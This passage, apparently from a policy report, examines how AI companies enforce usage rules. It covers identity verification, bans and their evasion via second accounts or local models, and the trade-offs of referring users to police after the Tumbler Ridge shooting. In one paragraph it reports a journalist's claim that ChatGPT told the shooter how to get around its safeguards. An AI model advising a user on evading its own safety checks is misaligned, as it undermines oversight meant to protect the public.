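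Checks tied to particular capabilities are a step towards trusted access, in which a developer reserves its most sensitive features for people it has verified. This could spare legitimate virologists false alarms and give them much more to lose from a ban. But verification establishes who people are and perhaps where they work, which may reveal little about their plans. The scientist who used a reseller's account to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses might well have had genuine credentials.

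Asking for documents also raises objections, because people must trust an AI company with a copy of their passport, and some have no suitable document. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a policy, in force since 12 November 2026, that bases access on where a user lives and who owns the user's company. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. If any of those who lost access live in a country that Anthropic serves, the check excluded them for their nationality, which is not one of the policy's stated criteria.

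A banned user can also switch to another company's model or run one on their own computer. OpenAI notes that the actors it investigates may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban therefore prevents only the harm that the next-best model wouldn't have helped with. Brown and colleagues argue that the gap between the two models can be large, because openly available models have historically trailed the leading commercial ones by at least six months. In their tests, a small open model did little better than guessing on biology questions that stronger models could help answer. However, they had chosen only questions that such weak models got wrong, so the test can't show how often a ban would deprive a user of much help.

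Companies could close some of these routes by sharing information about banned actors. But an innocent person banned by mistake at one company would then lose access to every major service, which is much harder to live with than losing one account. Sharing information also couldn't stop banned actors from using models they run at home.

### When to tell the police

A ban keeps someone off one service, and some users are dangerous with or without a chatbot. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had already banned her from ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether to close it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed it in June 2025 but did not contact the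 police, because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning".

The shooter also had a second account. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but discovered this account only after the police had released her name. The case shows that a person can get around a ban on a major service, even after human review of a serious violation, but it doesn't show how often that happens. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the shooter did with the second account, so it is unclear whether better detection would have given OpenAI a further warning.

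O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. The company no longer expects a conversation to include the target, means and timing of planned violence, because users may never mention all three. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to improve its detection of people who return after a ban.

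Looser criteria for referring users to the police will catch more dangerous people but also report more harmless ones. Suppose 1 user in 10 million is planning a killing, on a service with 700 million users. A monitor that detects 90% of planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users would flag 63 of the 70 planners, along with about 700,000 other people. If reviewers recognised every flagged planner and wrongly referred only one innocent person in 1,000, the police would receive 763 names, including those of the 63 planners. Many people would accept 700 needless police visits to prevent even a few murders. But if looser criteria led reviewers to wrongly refer one innocent person in 100, there would be 7,000 needless visits and the police would find no more planners, because reviewers were already referring every planner the monitor flagged.

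Many of those innocent referrals would probably be people who write violent fiction or confide dark thoughts to a chatbot. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that the response to the Tumbler Ridge case should be more openness from AI companies, not more reporting to police. Openness would let outsiders see how a company applies its threshold. But it would not have alerted anyone in June 2025, so it addresses concerns about privacy better than concerns about future attacks.

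In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should know about them (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, an order the company is challenging (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

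The shooter's chats matter because the main dispute is over what reviewers could reasonably have seen in June 2025. An American journalist later published some of them and reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said this raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Even damning chats would show only how one account looked to people who already knew what its owner did later. To judge the threshold fairly, an investigator would also need to see the accounts that looked equally alarming to reviewers but whose owners never hurt anyone.

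Police can also ask the company for user data. Under its policy on government requests (2026), OpenAI provides this data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 620 for other data. Police need to have a suspect already to make these requests. A referral from the company can identify someone unknown to them, which makes a correct referral more valuable but also means that a mistaken one is more intrusive. Referrals may also lead some people to stop confiding in commercial chatbots, or to use a model on their own computer, where no reviewer would see warning signs.
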